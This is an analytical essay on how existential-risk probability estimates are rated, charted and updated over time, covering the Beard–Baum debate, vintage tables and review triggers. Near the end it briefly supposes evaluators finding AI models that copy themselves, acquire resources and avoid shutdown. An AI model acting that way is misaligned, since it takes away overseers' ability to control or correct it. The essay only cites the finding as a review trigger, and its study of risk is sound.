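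Surveys score higher for rigour than simple extrapolation from records, because a calculation based on real events can still depend on a doubtful assumption. Beard and colleagues mention two research groups that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza. Their results differed by a factor of more than 10 million. A short record can also mislead, because an event with a 0.4% annual chance has a 67% chance of not happening in a century. Near misses can supplement a short record, as they did in Hellman's estimates for nuclear war.

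The ratings are informal and describe methods rather than hazards. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Baum described asteroid impact as one of the few risks that researchers can quantify with confidence. Researchers could not quantify the risk from AI with the same confidence, no matter how well they ran a survey.

Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied to the review by Beard and colleagues in a paper that he summarises in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). The review examined probability and set severity aside. Baum objected that the two cannot be separated, because the probability of an existential catastrophe is the probability that an event is severe enough to count as one. For example, a study of how often large volcanic eruptions happen does not give the probability that an eruption ends civilisation.

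He also noticed that the methods rated highest for quality were the hardest to use, and he questioned whether people always need such good estimates. If a precaution has no disadvantages, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Decision-makers are also often more interested in what an analysis teaches them about a danger than in the final number.

In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but argued that researchers could easily improve both. The errors in the 2020 spreadsheet support their argument, since writing down the number of years takes almost no effort. But the trial series supports Baum on severity. For eruptions, the share killed varies by a factor of 97 and the frequency by a factor of 65, so most of the range would remain even if old eruptions were better dated.

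The two groups' points suggest drawing the chart with solid, dashed and dotted lines for counts, models and judgements, and adding a separate label to show how much evidence supports each line. The label could use separate words for likelihood and confidence, as the UN's climate panel does. For example, "very unlikely, high confidence" would suit a large asteroid impact, and "unlikely, low confidence" would suit an AI catastrophe.

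A range around a probability can show how far new evidence could move the estimate. Suppose a reader thinks the annual risk of nuclear war is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. The reader's probability of war next year is then 0.55%, the same as for someone who is certain that the annual risk is 0.55%. After thirty years without a nuclear war, the first reader should think the 1% rate less likely and lower the estimate to 0.49%, while the second has no reason to change anything. The 2022 chart's author similarly suggests that an interval covers the probabilities he might reach after much more thought.

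### Updating the series

Aird intended his spreadsheet to be a "living document" that many people would help to maintain. In December 2021 he said in the comments on his post that he had thought of several improvements, and offered to review a new version and possibly pay for it. The front sheet of the current version (Aird) still has a request for someone to take over. It gives the date of the last update as 1 May 2023, so the spreadsheet cannot include Samotsvety's forecasts from October 2024, the AI Impacts results published in 2024 or the forecasts of the 2026 expert panel. A new reader could easily mistake it for a list of current opinion.

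Newer documents also repeat old figures. Hadshar's comparison, which appeared after the 2022 tournament, lists Metaculus forecasts of 3.99% for an AI catastrophe and 1.9% for near extinction. Both match Besiroglu's table from February 2021, which he had already replaced with lower figures in June 2022.

Economists face a similar problem because statistical offices revise their early estimates of a quarter's economic growth, sometimes for years. Economists keep every published version, or vintage, so they can tell what people knew at the time. A risk series could also keep every estimate, with one row for each year covered and one column for each estimate date. In the rows for 2031–2050, the October 2022 column would contain the AI experts' 0.24% annual risk of an AI catastrophe, and the June 2026 column would contain the panel's 0.086%.

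Each new column should include the reason for the change. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord distinguishes changes in a danger from changes in what people know about it. Climate change provides an example of each. Countries' emissions are heading for a much lower path than the worst one scientists had considered, which reduces the danger itself. Scientists have also narrowed their likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, so people learned that the most extreme outcomes had always been less likely than they thought.

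| What changed | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Lower carbon emissions | Change the values from that date onwards |
| Knowledge of the danger | A narrower range for warming | Recalculate all years, including past ones |
| A mistake in the source | The corrected curve for past epidemics | Recalculate all years and mark the old version as wrong |
| The people or the wording | The 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel | Start a separate line |

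Some sources can report only the direction of a change. Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen since his 2020 book and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new probabilities because he had rounded the old ones, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much. With this rounding, a risk can triple without changing the published number. The series should keep Ord's 2020 figures with their original date and add his 2024 comments as notes.

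Asking the same people again is the best way to separate a change of opinion from a change in who answered, but people drop out. In the tournament's separate surveys on pathogens, the number of biology experts fell from 14 to 7 and the number of superforecasters from 89 to 73. The organisers found that the changes they reported still held when they counted only people who had answered both times. Every update should include this check.

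Even the same person's answers can vary without new evidence. Beard and colleagues describe a study of sea-level rise that asked experts the same question two years apart, without letting them look up their first answers. They point out that an expert whose answer changed might have had no firm basis for the first one, or might have learned something since. Asking a few people again after two weeks, when little new evidence has arrived, would help to separate these explanations. If answers typically double or halve within two weeks, a doubling over a year is only weak evidence that people have learned something.

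When organisers have to change a question's wording, they can give the old version to a random half of the panel and the new version to the other half. If the old wording produces 4% and the new one 6% in the same month, a later reader knows that a rise from 4% to 6% may come from the wording alone.

An annual review on a fixed date would suit most of the lines. Before each review, the person in charge should recalculate every annual risk using the years left in the forecast, so that a fixed end date does not create a false trend. A line could turn grey once its newest estimate is more than, say, three years old. The nuclear experts' forecasts date from spring 2024, so the middle nuclear line would turn grey in 2027 without a new survey.

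Some events should trigger a review before the annual date. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a method for finding these events. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change participants' views on AI risk. They also measured how informative each question was about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

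An event can be a good trigger for a review even if it would make a poor survey question. The sceptics in the follow-up to the 2022 tournament thought evaluators were very unlikely to find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, so asking about this would reveal little on average. But watching for such a finding takes almost no effort, and the finding would justify an immediate review because it would have raised the sceptics' estimate tenfold.

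The trigger should lead to a new survey rather than automatically change the line. When AI matched the top virologists, an automatic rule would have raised the estimated annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, but the median in the later survey was still 0.3%. Until a new survey is ready, the chart could show 1.5% as a provisional point beside the old line.
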